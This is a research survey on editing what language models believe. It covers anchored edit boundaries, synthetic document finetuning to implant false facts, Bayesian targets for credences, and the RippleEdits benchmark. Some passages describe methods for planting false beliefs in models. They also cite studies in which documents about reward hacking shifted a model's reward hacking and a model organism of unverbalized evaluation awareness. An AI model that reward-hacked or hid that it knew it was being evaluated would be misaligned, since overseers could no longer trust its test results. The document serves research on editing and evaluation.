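### The anchor and what follows from it

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, set out formally what a bare fact lacks. Let K be the set of statements that the model accepts before the edit, and E the statements that the edit adds. The missing piece is the anchor, A, which here is a whole subset of K. Given an anchor, three definitions determine the result:

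- **Editing boundary:** B(A ∪ E), everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. B is the deductive closure, which AGM writes as Cn.
- **Deleted beliefs:** D = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∈ B(A ∪ E)}. The model gives up an old belief if the boundary contains its negation.
- **Edited knowledge:** K′ = B((K \ D) ∪ E). The model keeps its other beliefs, adds the edit and accepts whatever follows.

The scope of the edit is the difference between K and K′. The boundary is slightly different because it also includes the anchor, which doesn't change.

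Liu and colleagues add a condition to keep K′ consistent. If a statement k follows from the beliefs the model keeps, the boundary must not contain ¬k.

Suppose that K contains only four statements about the tower:

- P: The tower is in Paris.
- F: The tower is in France.
- R: Rome is in Italy.
- H: The tower is 330 metres tall.

The edit is T, "The tower is in Rome." Suppose also that B can use simple rules of geography: a building is in one city at a time, it is in the same country as its city, and France and Italy don't overlap. The table shows how the result depends on the anchor.

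| Anchor | What the boundary adds | Beliefs deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and H | The tower is in Italy | P and F | Consistent, with the tower in Italy |
| F and H | Rome is in France | P and R | Consistent, with Rome in France |
| Nothing | Only what T implies by itself | P | Contradictory |
| F, R and H | A contradiction | All four | The model knows only T and what follows from it |

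### Why the two simplest anchors fail

An editor who doesn't want to choose an anchor might use none, or every belief that the edit doesn't directly contradict. Liu and colleagues prove that both choices break their consistency condition whenever an edit is compatible with each of two old beliefs, such as F and R, but not with both together.

With no anchor (A = ∅), it doesn't follow that the tower is in Italy, because that inference needs R as a premise. So ¬F ∉ B(E), and the deletion rule removes "the tower is in Paris" but leaves "the tower is in France" (F). The edited model is then committed to T, R and F, which can't all be true, and therefore to every statement, a result Liu and colleagues call knowledge explosion.

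The largest anchor is A = {p ∈ K : ¬p ∉ B(E)}. The tower sentences are enough to show that it is inconsistent with the edit:

1. T alone doesn't imply ¬R, because the tower could be in Rome while Rome is in Italy. So R is in the anchor.
2. T alone doesn't imply ¬F, because France could contain Rome. So F is in the anchor.
3. T and R together imply that the tower is in Italy, and therefore ¬F.
4. The anchor and the edit together therefore imply both F and ¬F.

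Liu and colleagues conclude that this anchor also causes an explosion. But they assume in their proof that the anchor survives the deletion, and here it doesn't. A contradictory boundary contains the negation of every belief, so the deletion rule removes all of K, including the tower's height. This leaves the model with too few beliefs rather than every possible belief, which is no better.

They also prove that at least one anchor always satisfies the condition. The first two rows of the table show that more than one can, so the theorem doesn't determine whether an editor should move the tower to Italy or Rome to France.

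### What the framework assumes

Like a belief set in AGM, K is deductively closed, so it includes all its own consequences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is at best approximately true of language models. It also makes open questions impossible. Before the edit, the model believes that the tower is not in Rome. Two further statements follow from this by logic alone:

- The tower is not in Rome, or it stands beside the Tiber.
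- The tower is not in Rome, or it does not stand beside the Tiber.

If K is closed under logical consequence and contains the belief that the tower isn't in Rome, it also contains both "if the tower is in Rome, it is beside the Tiber" and "if the tower is in Rome, it isn't beside the Tiber". If the anchor leaves the tower's site open, the boundary contains the negation of neither, so the model keeps both. Adding "the tower is in Rome" then implies that the tower is beside the Tiber and that it isn't. The same argument works for any question that the edit leaves open. To avoid this contradiction, K has to be a belief base, which leaves out derived beliefs.

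Nobody can compute everything that follows from a set of ordinary English sentences, so the framework uses a second language model as the judge. A statement counts as following from a set if the judge, with the set in its prompt, gives the relevant completion a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is less than 0.5. The edited model's knowledge is defined similarly. For instance, it counts as knowing where Messi was born if it gives "Argentina" a high enough probability after "Messi was born in".

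A judge model makes the theory usable, but its own beliefs affect its judgments. Any capable model has learned that Rome is in Italy, so even with an empty anchor it will probably infer that the tower is in Italy, using a fact that nobody wrote into the anchor.

### Replacing a fact with an event

Two conflicting answers to the same prompt can't both have a probability above one half, so Liu and colleagues expected contradictions to appear as uncertainty. They tested this by asking models which country a city was in, with and without first stating that it was near a city in a different country. The statement lowered the probability of the model's most likely answer, and the drop seemed larger in models that reasoned better.

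A drop in certainty may be reasonable. If Paris is near Tokyo, at least one of the cities must have moved, and the statement leaves open which. The experiment put the edit in the prompt, so it is better evidence of how models reason about a bare fact than of how weight editing affects them.

The researchers then replaced bare facts with short descriptions of events. They started with 21,918 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts, and had GPT-3.5-turbo discard those that no future event could bring about. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote events for the remaining 15,157. In one, Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. The dates make clear that this edit records a change and that she played the violin before.

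Models answered questions with more certainty when they had the event description than when they had the fact alone. Many of the questions came from the event descriptions, which gave those descriptions an advantage, but certainty also rose on a second set of questions based only on the original facts. Higher certainty doesn't mean the answers were right.

For the final test, the researchers chose 500 events and wrote five questions about each. They wrote one of the five to be unanswerable, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practised. A benchmark can test an open question this way, by making "I don't know" the correct answer.

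The main model was LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which is now very old. An automatic measure scored how consistent its answers to the answerable questions were with the edit. The model scored 0.347 before editing, 0.344 after a single ROME edit, and 0.739 with the event in its prompt (in-context editing). Self-Edit, the researchers' own method, has the model write questions about the event, answer them with the event provided, and train on the results. This method scored 0.523. When the prompt held 59 events at once, the score for in-context editing fell to 0.495, while Self-Edit's stayed at 0.523.

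Self-Edit did badly on open questions. The trained model recognized only about 30% of the unanswerable questions, and only about 30% of its "I don't know" answers were correct. Saying "I don't know" at random would have been correct 20% of the time, because 20% of the questions were unanswerable.

Another advantage of events is that one can change many facts together. *ViAdminShift* (2026) makes this point about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, and notes that even benchmarks of real changes usually insert each fact separately. It tests whether models that can state the headline about the reform can also state its consequences for individual wards.

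Liu and colleagues did not try writing out the anchor by hand. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* comes closer by generating a list of facts to change and a list of facts to preserve for each edit. When the US president changes from Biden to Trump, the First Lady is on the first list, and the country's capital, currency, language and continent are on the second. But an anchor must also help an editor work out what should change, as "Rome is in Italy" does for the country the tower is in. Knowing the US currency doesn't help an editor work out who the First Lady is.

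### Describing a whole world

In SDF, a model writes documents from a description called a universe context, which is a fuller specification than a short event. According to Slocum and colleagues, it includes background, supporting reasoning and possible implications, partly to settle ripple effects that the main claim leaves open. For example, the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, F = Gm₁m₂/r³, instead of an inverse square law leaves open whether the length of the Earth's year changes or something preserves it.

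The new law alone doesn't settle this. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius r around a star of mass M, the period is:

- Inverse square law: 2π√(r³/GM)
- Inverse cube law: 2πr²/√(G′M)

G′ is a new constant with different units from G, so somebody has to choose its value. If G′ is G multiplied by the Earth's present distance from the Sun, the Sun's pull on the Earth and the length of the Earth's year stay the same. But a year on Mars lasts about 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9, and the Earth pulls on the Moon nearly 400 times as hard as now. Under an inverse cube law, a planet whose orbit isn't perfectly circular also eventually spirals into its star or escapes, so the Earth couldn't keep its slightly oval orbit.

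An editor could accept all this and describe a very different solar system, or keep the observed orbits and add that some other force corrects for the new law. A test of whether the model uses the wrong formula in physics problems could use either world, but a question about the calendar could have a different answer in each.

A longer specification helps only if the editing method can use it. Slocum and colleagues broke universe contexts into single sentences for AlphaEdit because it has to link a short subject to a short object. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" was too short for the model to connect with the rest of the story, while longer sentences interfered with the edit. SDF avoids this problem because it trains on whole documents.

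### Which features of the documents matter

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of documents matter most for implanting a belief. They started with poor documents, which contradicted the universe context in places, supported it only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise the documents to improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context, or making them support it more directly, substantially strengthened the implanted belief, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

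The apparent credibility of the sources made no clear difference either. The model believed the false fact about equally whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

For a fixed number of documents, generating them from a wider variety of prompts had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in related reasoning.

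Of these findings, the one about consistency matters most to someone writing a specification. If the universe context doesn't settle the length of the year, one generated textbook may give 365 days and another 290. The writer should either settle such a question or tell the document generator to avoid it.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the most absurd claims, so an editor who wants a model to consider a supposition without believing it can't rely on a disclaimer. Training on chats in which the model had instructions to pretend did prevent the belief from forming.

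### Where the claim comes from

People use a claim's source to judge how far to trust the claim and what else to doubt if the claim turns out to be wrong. Hase and colleagues point out that editing benchmarks don't distinguish edits that a model should accept from those it should resist. A model should accept a developer's correction, but it should resist a stranger's attempt to remove its safeguards by further training, as well as many false claims that users make in conversation.

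Models respond to the source a prompt gives for a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the same wrong answer changed models' answers far more often when it seemed to come from a credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all nine models in its arithmetic tests adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a tool than to the user. The models responded to the claimed source whether or not it was authenticated, so anyone who controls the prompt can exploit this.

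In the SDF experiments, by contrast, the credibility of the sources hardly mattered. Naming a trustworthy source may therefore strengthen an in-context edit but do little for SDF. A specification should name the source either way, because testers need to know what the model should say when a user asks how it knows. It should also state whose later claims, if any, the model should accept when they contradict the edit.

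### Further edits hidden in the context

Any added context contains further claims, and an editor may not notice that some of them are also edits. One of Liu and colleagues' events moves the metal band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia. It also gives the band a new sound, influenced by Philadelphia's music scene, and attributes the band's popularity to this mixture of styles. A test question then asks what made the band popular, so a model scores better for learning something that doesn't follow from the move.

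Similar additions appear in Slocum and colleagues' universe contexts:

- They often describe one false fact as baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, but the full version also tells bakers to use frozen butter and to add olive oil, vinegar and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
- A false account of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas reverses the result, renames the "Value Them Both" amendment "Value the Unborn" and mentions a Camden County, which Kansas doesn't have. The edited model repeated both the new name and the county.
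- A claim about financial traders cites a researcher called Elena Marconi, who doesn't exist. The edited model later cited her when a user asked for advice on a university curriculum.

Rules that add consequences automatically can do the same. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses the rule that a person's mother is the spouse of their father. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the system queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets Mary, and replaces Rose with Mary as Alice's mother. But if the edit corrects a mistake about who Alice's father is, Rose is almost certainly still her mother. The rule works only if Alice's parents are married to each other, which the edit doesn't imply.

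Hidden edits can also change what a model does. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents about whether Anthropic's Claude exploits flaws in how its tasks are scored. The documents discussed this behavior without giving examples of it, but training on them could make the model do it more or less often.

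Much of the added content comes from other models, so a person may never read it. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers wrote a universe context with help from Claude Opus 4.6. Their software extracted the key facts, and smaller models planned and wrote about 56,000 documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) started with 11 key facts and generated 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. A person can check the universe context and the key facts, but can only sample the documents.

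Liu and colleagues' boundary suggests checking whether each sentence in the context follows from the anchor and the edit. A sentence that doesn't follow, and that the model didn't already believe, is a further edit, which the editor can either delete or add openly to the specification. Some additions are worth keeping, such as the date the tower moved, because they settle many other questions.

### A specification for the Eiffel Tower edit

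The specification below is for a researcher who wants a model to believe, falsely, that the tower moved to Rome in 2025. The model should treat the move as a recorded change.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edited statement | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. |
| Kind of edit | A recorded change. The tower stood in Paris until 2025. |
| Added event | In 2025, engineers took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome. |
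| Source | A joint announcement by the two cities. The model should not accept a user's unsupported claim that the tower is still in Paris or has moved again. |
| Anchors | Rome is in Italy. Paris is in France. No borders have changed. History before 2025 is as the model already believes. |
| Must change | The tower and its restaurants are in Rome, Italy. The tower is no longer on the Champ de Mars. The tallest structure in Paris is the Montparnasse Tower. |
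| Must stay (checked) | The tower is 330 metres tall. It stood in Paris in 1950. It was the entrance arch of the 1889 World's Fair, which took place in Paris. The Louvre is in Paris. |
| Open | Where in Rome the tower stands and what was there before. What now occupies its old site. Who paid for the move. The model should say that it doesn't know. |
| Open answers that must agree | If the model does suggest a site in Rome, it must not also describe another structure as still standing there. |
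| How far to follow the consequences | Follow definitions and simple comparisons as far as they go. Follow effects on people's behaviour for one step, such as the number of visitors to each city. |
| Limits on generated documents | Do not invent names, costs, reasons for the move or a site in Rome. |
| Everything else | Stays as it is by default. A tester should look at the reason for any other change before counting it as an error. |

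Suppose a generated news article reports that the mayor of Rome reopened the tower on the Aventine Hill. The article agrees with the edited statement and sounds plausible, but a reviewer should reject it. It names a specific site for the tower, which the specification leaves open, and it describes a reopening that doesn't follow from the anchors and the edit.

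## Giving probabilities to consequences that are likely but not certain

The labels "must change", "must stay" and "open" suit questions that an edit either settles or leaves untouched, but an edit often makes a consequence more or less likely without settling it. Suppose a model believes that Arthur Green studied at Ashby, a school where 80% of graduates become architects, and an edit corrects this to Barton, where only 10% do. Green is now much less likely to be an architect, but he may still be one. Labelling his occupation "must change" would be too strong, and labelling it "must stay" would ignore the new information. "Open" is closer, but it leaves out roughly how likely each answer is, which the editor knows.

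### Conditioning on evidence

Bayesians describe an agent by its credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most of them accept two rules. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and an agent who learns E must condition on it. To do so, the agent gives zero credence to every possibility in which E is false, then multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1. The new credence in a hypothesis H is:

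P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Suppose the model starts with a credence of 10/11 that Green went to Ashby and 1/11 that he went to Barton. The table shows its credences before any edit, after an edit that makes it certain he went to Barton, and after one that makes it 95% confident he did.

| Possibility | Before the edit | Barton certain | Barton 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby, architect | 0.727 | 0 | 0.040 |
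| Ashby, another occupation | 0.182 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Barton, architect | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| Barton, another occupation | 0.082 | 0.900 | 0.855 |
| Total for "architect" | 0.736 | 0.100 | 0.135 |

Conditioning also works from occupation to school. Conditioning on "Green is not an architect" lowers the model's credence that he went to Ashby from 0.91 to 0.69. This is right if the edit corrects an error, because conditioning, like AGM revision, is a rule for learning about a world that stays the same. But if Green gave up architecture last year to become a baker, then he used to be an architect, which makes Ashby more likely. The editor therefore has to condition on the whole career change, not just on "Green is not an architect".

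### When the evidence is itself uncertain

Conditioning makes the agent certain of E, and no later conditioning can undo that. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more flexible rule. In his example, a gambler knows that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. A glance at the dark sky makes her more confident that the course will be muddy, though not certain, so she also becomes more confident that Mudrunner will win. If the new credence in E is e, Jeffrey's rule gives:

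P_new(H) = P(H | E) × e + P(H | not E) × (1 − e)

For Green, this is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.135, as in the last column of the table. The anchors of the edit are the two conditional probabilities that the rule keeps, 10% for Barton's graduates and 80% for Ashby's. The rule is also a form of minimal change. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) cites a result that no other credences that give E its new probability diverge less from the old ones.

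An editor who writes "95%" must also specify what the number means. In Jeffrey's rule, it is the credence the model should end up with, while in Judea Pearl's method, it is the strength of the new evidence, which the model has to combine with what it already believed. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) compares the two using a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that somebody is 80% sure came out positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% chance of disease, and Pearl's method gives 3%.

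The difference is large for Green too. Evidence of 95% strength is 19 times as likely if he went to Barton as if he went to Ashby. The model started with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of Ashby, so under Pearl's method it ends with odds of 19 to 10 in favour of Barton, a credence of only 0.66. Its credence that Green is an architect is then 0.34.

Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief and Pearl's method to improve one, but admits that this guidance is vague. Jeffrey's rule suits a developer's correction, because the developer usually has in mind what the model should end up believing, while Pearl's method suits a report of doubtful reliability. The choice also matters when one edit follows another. If one edit makes Barton 95% likely and the next makes Ashby 95% likely, Jeffrey's rule leaves the model at 95% for Ashby because that edit came last. Under Pearl's method the two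 pieces of evidence cancel out, and the model returns to 10/11.

Jeffrey's rule has a weakness that matters for edits based on a named source. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg describes someone who glances at a jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red. If they later learn that the lighting is deceptive, they should become less confident again. But before the glance, the lighting had no bearing on the bean's colour, and raising the probability of "red" by Jeffrey's rule cannot connect the two. Similarly, if an alumni list is the reason for changing Green's school to Barton, the model should be able to revise that belief on learning that the list is unreliable. The edit therefore has to include the list as well as the school.

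### Why one label cannot fit every model

Even with a rule, the right change depends on what the model believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A green apple fits the second statement, so seeing one ought to support the first, although it seems odd that anyone could learn about ravens by looking at an apple.

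A common Bayesian answer is that the apple does provide evidence, but how much depends on how many objects the observer thinks are left to see. Suppose a model has seen every object except N of them, and gives equal credence to two possibilities: all ravens are black, or exactly one of the N objects is a green raven. It then learns that one of the N, picked at random, is a green apple. If the model learns from this only that the object is not the green raven, its credence that all ravens are black becomes N/(2N − 1). This is 1 when N is 1, but 0.5025 when N is 100, barely above the initial 0.5.

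Prior beliefs can even reverse the direction of the change. The statistician I. J. Good imagined someone who knows that they live in one of two worlds. One has a hundred black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has a thousand black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the world with the white raven. Someone who began with even odds and then saw a black raven picked should therefore lower their credence in "all ravens are black" from 50% to 9%.

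Two models can therefore respond correctly to the same edit and end up with different credences. A model that believes 60% of Barton's graduates are architects should give Green a 61% chance of being an architect after the edit, not 13.5%. A benchmark with a single target would mark one of these models wrong because of a difference that existed before the edit.

One remedy is to calculate a separate target for each model. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models give in to users' opinions, asks a model for its prior credence and for how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should believe after seeing the evidence. However, a model with absurd but consistent beliefs would get a perfect score. A tester who also wants accurate beliefs needs to check the model's initial beliefs, for example by asking it before the edit what share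 of Barton's graduates are architects.

### An invented world with exact targets

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by controlling all of their model's training data. They generated text about an invented world, trained a language model on it from scratch, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same text. The Bayesian model's probabilities served as the targets.

Hase and colleagues took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept ten relations. They paired the relations so that the value of one made certain values of another more likely. In their data, a person's occupation depends on their school, citizenship depends on birthplace, and a player's team depends on their position. They chose the pairs mainly by how often the relations occurred together, so the links, such as one from a sport to a time zone, are statistical and need not be causal.

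The text covered 100,000 facts in 204 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Each fact had ten simple sentences. At least six gave the main answer, and the rest could give a different one. Other sentences called a claim true or false, or joined claims with "and", "or" and "not". The language model had 83 million parameters. After about five passes through the text, it could reproduce more than 90% of the facts.

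The Bayesian model is a Categorical-Dirichlet model, which in practice means that it counts. It treats the object of each fact as a draw from a set of unknown probabilities, and its prior has the same effect as having already seen every possible object once. If n_o is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, then:

P(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / (sum of 1 + n over all possible objects)

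For a relation that depends on another, the model averages over the possible values of the one it depends on. For occupation, which depends on school, this gives:

P(occupation | person) = sum over all schools of P(school | person) × P(occupation | school)

An edit counts as n extra sentences. Hase and colleagues defined two ways to set n, either fixing it at 1,000 or using the smallest value that raises the edited fact's probability to at least 0.95. Fixing n specifies how strong the evidence is, as in Pearl's method, while the 0.95 target specifies the resulting belief, as in Jeffrey's rule. All their reported results use the 0.95 target.

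These formulas give the figures for Arthur Green. Suppose nine sentences put him at Ashby, none put him at Barton, and there are no other schools.

1. Before the edit, the probability of Ashby is (1 + 9)/(2 + 9) = 10/11, and that of Barton is 1/11.
2. The probability that Green is an architect is 0.8 × 10/11 + 0.1 × 1/11, or about 0.74.
3. An edit of weight n brings Barton to (1 + n)/(11 + n). This reaches 0.95 when n is 189, because 190/200 = 0.95.
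4. The probability of "architect" is now 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135.

The targets depend on choices in the Bayesian model, including the number of possible answers. With ten possible schools instead of two, the same nine sentences would give Ashby a probability of only 10/19, or 53%, and the edit would need a weight of 341. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would also be reasonable, such as one in which evidence for one school also counts as evidence for similar schools.

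### How the edited model compared

The researchers made 5,000 edits and tested each one separately. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights, and limited each addition to rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. This is very similar to what ROME does. About half the edits repeated the main answer in the text, and the rest contradicted it.

The table gives results for the most informative edits, those that should have changed the answer to a downstream question. Accuracy is how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's, and error is the average gap between their probabilities.

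| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact, such as Green's school | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Its consequence, such as Green's occupation | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another person's school | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another person's occupation | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edits changed the right answers, so a model that kept giving its old ones would score close to zero. The fall from 97% to 1% therefore doesn't mean that the edit scrambled the model's answers. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that change. It also failed to accept the edited sentence when the words "is true" followed it. Across all 5,000 edits, accuracy on downstream questions fell only from 93% to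 76%, partly because many edits required no change to the answers.

Some edits corrected facts that the model had failed to learn. Accuracy on those facts rose from 0% to 100%, and accuracy on the downstream questions stayed high, at 97%. The downstream answers were already right before the edit, so this result is not evidence that corrections spread.

The Bayesian model's probabilities for occupations are less clearly right outside the invented world. Its formula makes a person's occupation depend only on their school, so sentences about that person's own occupation have no separate effect. This suits a world whose makers generated occupations from schools. But a real biography might show that Green designed buildings for thirty years, in which case learning that he studied at Barton should barely affect the belief that he is an architect. A specification for a real edit should therefore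 mention any independent evidence for the downstream belief.

### What a small model can and cannot show

The advantage of training a model from scratch is that researchers know exactly what evidence it had. They can say that a credence of 0.7 should have been 0.135, whereas someone testing a commercial chatbot can usually say only that the credence should have been lower. The consequences are also only probable, unlike those that RippleEdits tests.

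The disadvantage is that it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the edit or from the model. The 83-million-parameter model memorized its text without learning what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and its probabilities were already far from the targets before any edit. It may never have learned that schools affect occupations, since it could answer the questions by memorizing each person's occupation separately. In that case, changing the school would give the model no reason to change the occupation. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The experiment shows that an edit can completely succeed in changing the targeted fact and leave its probable consequences unchanged, but not how often this happens in a capable model.

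Several later studies tested larger models by putting evidence in the prompt, which shows how well they reason from what they read. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models followed Bayes' theorem more closely, but that every model tested, up to about 14 billion parameters, changed its credences too little. In log odds, where a slope of 1 would be correct, the largest Qwen 2.5 model had a slope of 0.48.

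*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) used a task with the same structure as the school and occupation example. A model read a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, were better at inferring the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. So even without a weight edit, a model can get the upstream belief right and fail to use it in its predictions.

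Models update probabilities much more accurately when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the probabilities for an invented world of proteins and asked them to update on experimental results. All five open-weight models did badly without reasoning, but the three that supported reasoning came close to the exact answers when they used it. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly without code but came close to the right answers when it could run code.

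A capable model might therefore work out the odds for Green's occupation if it recalled his new school and the figures for its graduates while reasoning. To do so, it must be able to use the edited fact, not only repeat it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts in sequence. The models were better at using a new fact to answer unseen questions when they trained on varied examples than when they trained on strict repetition. But a model could learn to use the fact about Green's school in this way and still give the wrong probability for his occupation.

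### Asking people for the probabilities

For real facts, somebody has to supply the target probabilities. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. If a model is edited to believe that the species is a vertebrate, what probability should it assign to the species being venomous? Most people don't know enough zoology to answer, and experts may reasonably disagree because nobody knows what the undiscovered species are like. People are also generally poor at estimating probabilities accurately.

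Combining several annotators' answers can hide disagreement. If half say 10% and half say 90%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes, and a majority vote would not show the disagreement at all. It is better to keep every answer and ask annotators for their reasons, since they may have relied on different background beliefs.

A specification can often avoid a precise number. For Green, it might require the probability of "architect" to fall, accept anything between 5% and 25%, and record the assumed shares for the two schools as anchors. Before counting a probability outside that range as a failure, the tester can check whether the model held different beliefs about the schools. For the new species, the editor may be sure only that "vertebrate" should matter, and could leave the size of the change open.

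### Whether a model's confidence lies in its probabilities or its words

A tester can check a target of 13.5% only if they know where to find the model's probability. Hase and colleagues point out that a language model can express uncertainty in two ways. When asked for Beyoncé's last album, it can give the words "Cowboy Carter" a probability of 80%, or it can write "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 100%.

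An edit can change either the probability a model assigns to an answer or the confidence it states in words, without changing the other. Suppose a developer wants to raise the model's confidence in the answer "Cowboy Carter" to 95%. Training the model to give that title a probability of 95% may not change the "80% sure" it writes afterward. Training it to always write "Cowboy Carter, I am 95% sure of it" teaches it to give the title a probability of 100%, so anyone who reads only that probability will think the model is overconfident.

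Hase and colleagues could not say whether a model's token probabilities or its words better show its real credence. Models without chat training may express uncertainty mainly through probabilities. Training on human ratings encourages models to state their uncertainty in words or leave it out, and makes the probabilities less accurate on some benchmarks. Imran and colleagues used token probabilities, but they also say it is unclear whether these reflect the beliefs a model would act on.

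Researchers can also look for credences in a model's internal activity, where the results may differ again. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that, in the early rounds of a game, a model's internal belief updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the updates it stated. But finding a credence inside a model doesn't show that it affects the model's output. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers could change a model's recommendations by injecting a new belief into its internal activity, but not in the upper layers, where they could still read the belief.

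A tester should check both the probabilities an edited model gives and the words it uses, and should ask related questions in separate conversations, because a single conversation can make the model look more coherent than it is. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the answers broke a basic law of probability in more than half the cases for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a law in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of thirty.

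A credence also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In the Bayesian model, counts of 19 out of 20 and 190 out of 200, including the prior, both give 0.95. After ten more sentences against the belief, the smaller record gives 0.63 and the larger one 0.90. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines this difference in models that estimate how often an event occurs. Two ways of altering the internal activity of Qwen3.8-27B failed to give a short record the weight of a long one. An editor who wants a belief to survive contrary evidence should therefore specify how much contrary evidence it should survive, and test the model with that amount.

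## Testing whether the consequences follow

To compare a model with a specification, a tester must first turn the specification's entries into questions. The table shows such questions for part of the specification in which the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome in 2025.

| Entry | Question or task | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited statement | In which city is the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Kind of edit: a recorded change | Where did the tower stand in 1950? | Paris |
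| Must change: the tallest structure in Paris | What is the tallest structure in Paris? | The Montparnasse Tower |
| Must change: the tower has left the Champ de Mars | Plan a day's sightseeing on foot in Paris. | A route without the tower |
| Open: the site in Rome | Which metro station in Rome is nearest to the tower? | The model doesn't know |

A model could pass a test of the edited statement just by repeating it. The question about the tallest structure is harder because it doesn't mention the tower. The sightseeing task tests whether the model relies on the edit when nobody asks about it, as the working definition of belief requires.

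The tester should also ask the original model these questions. If the original model has no information about the Montparnasse Tower, the edited model's failure to name it is not evidence that the edit went wrong.

### The six kinds of question in RippleEdits

RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, generates such questions automatically from Wikidata. The table shows how its six criteria apply to an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

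| Criterion | What it tests | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule | Prince is Carminowe's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The edit combined with a fact about the new object | Carminowe's profession is among the professions of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | The edit combined with a fact that leads to the subject | The founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, has Carminowe as a sibling |
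| Subject aliasing | The edit under another name for the subject | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson |
| Preservation | Other objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince has the same mother as before |

The benchmark contains 5,000 edits according to the paper's abstract, but the counts in its table of statistics add up to 4,000. In the table, 2,000 edits insert facts that were new to Wikidata in 2022 and 2023. The other 2,000 are false, half of them about entities from across Wikidata and half about popular ones. To make a false edit, the software replaces a fact's object with a random one that occurs with the same relation. In one edit, for example, Bill Gates's spouse becomes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions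 on average.

The labels come from a table that Cohen and colleagues wrote by hand. For each relation r, they listed the relations D_r that depend on it, such as sibling, brother, sister, aunt and uncle for "mother". They also wrote a rule for working out the new answer for each dependent relation. Questions about relations on the list test logical generalization, while questions about other relations test relation specificity, where the answer must stay the same.

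This table specifies the scope of every edit to a given relation. The benchmark covers 54 relations, so there are 54 × 53 = 2,862 ordered pairs to judge. At a minute per pair, one person would need about 48 hours. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes a way to generate rules from a knowledge graph built around the entities in each question. With this method, nobody has to write the rules, but someone still has to decide whether each one suits the edit.

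### Which of the labels are right

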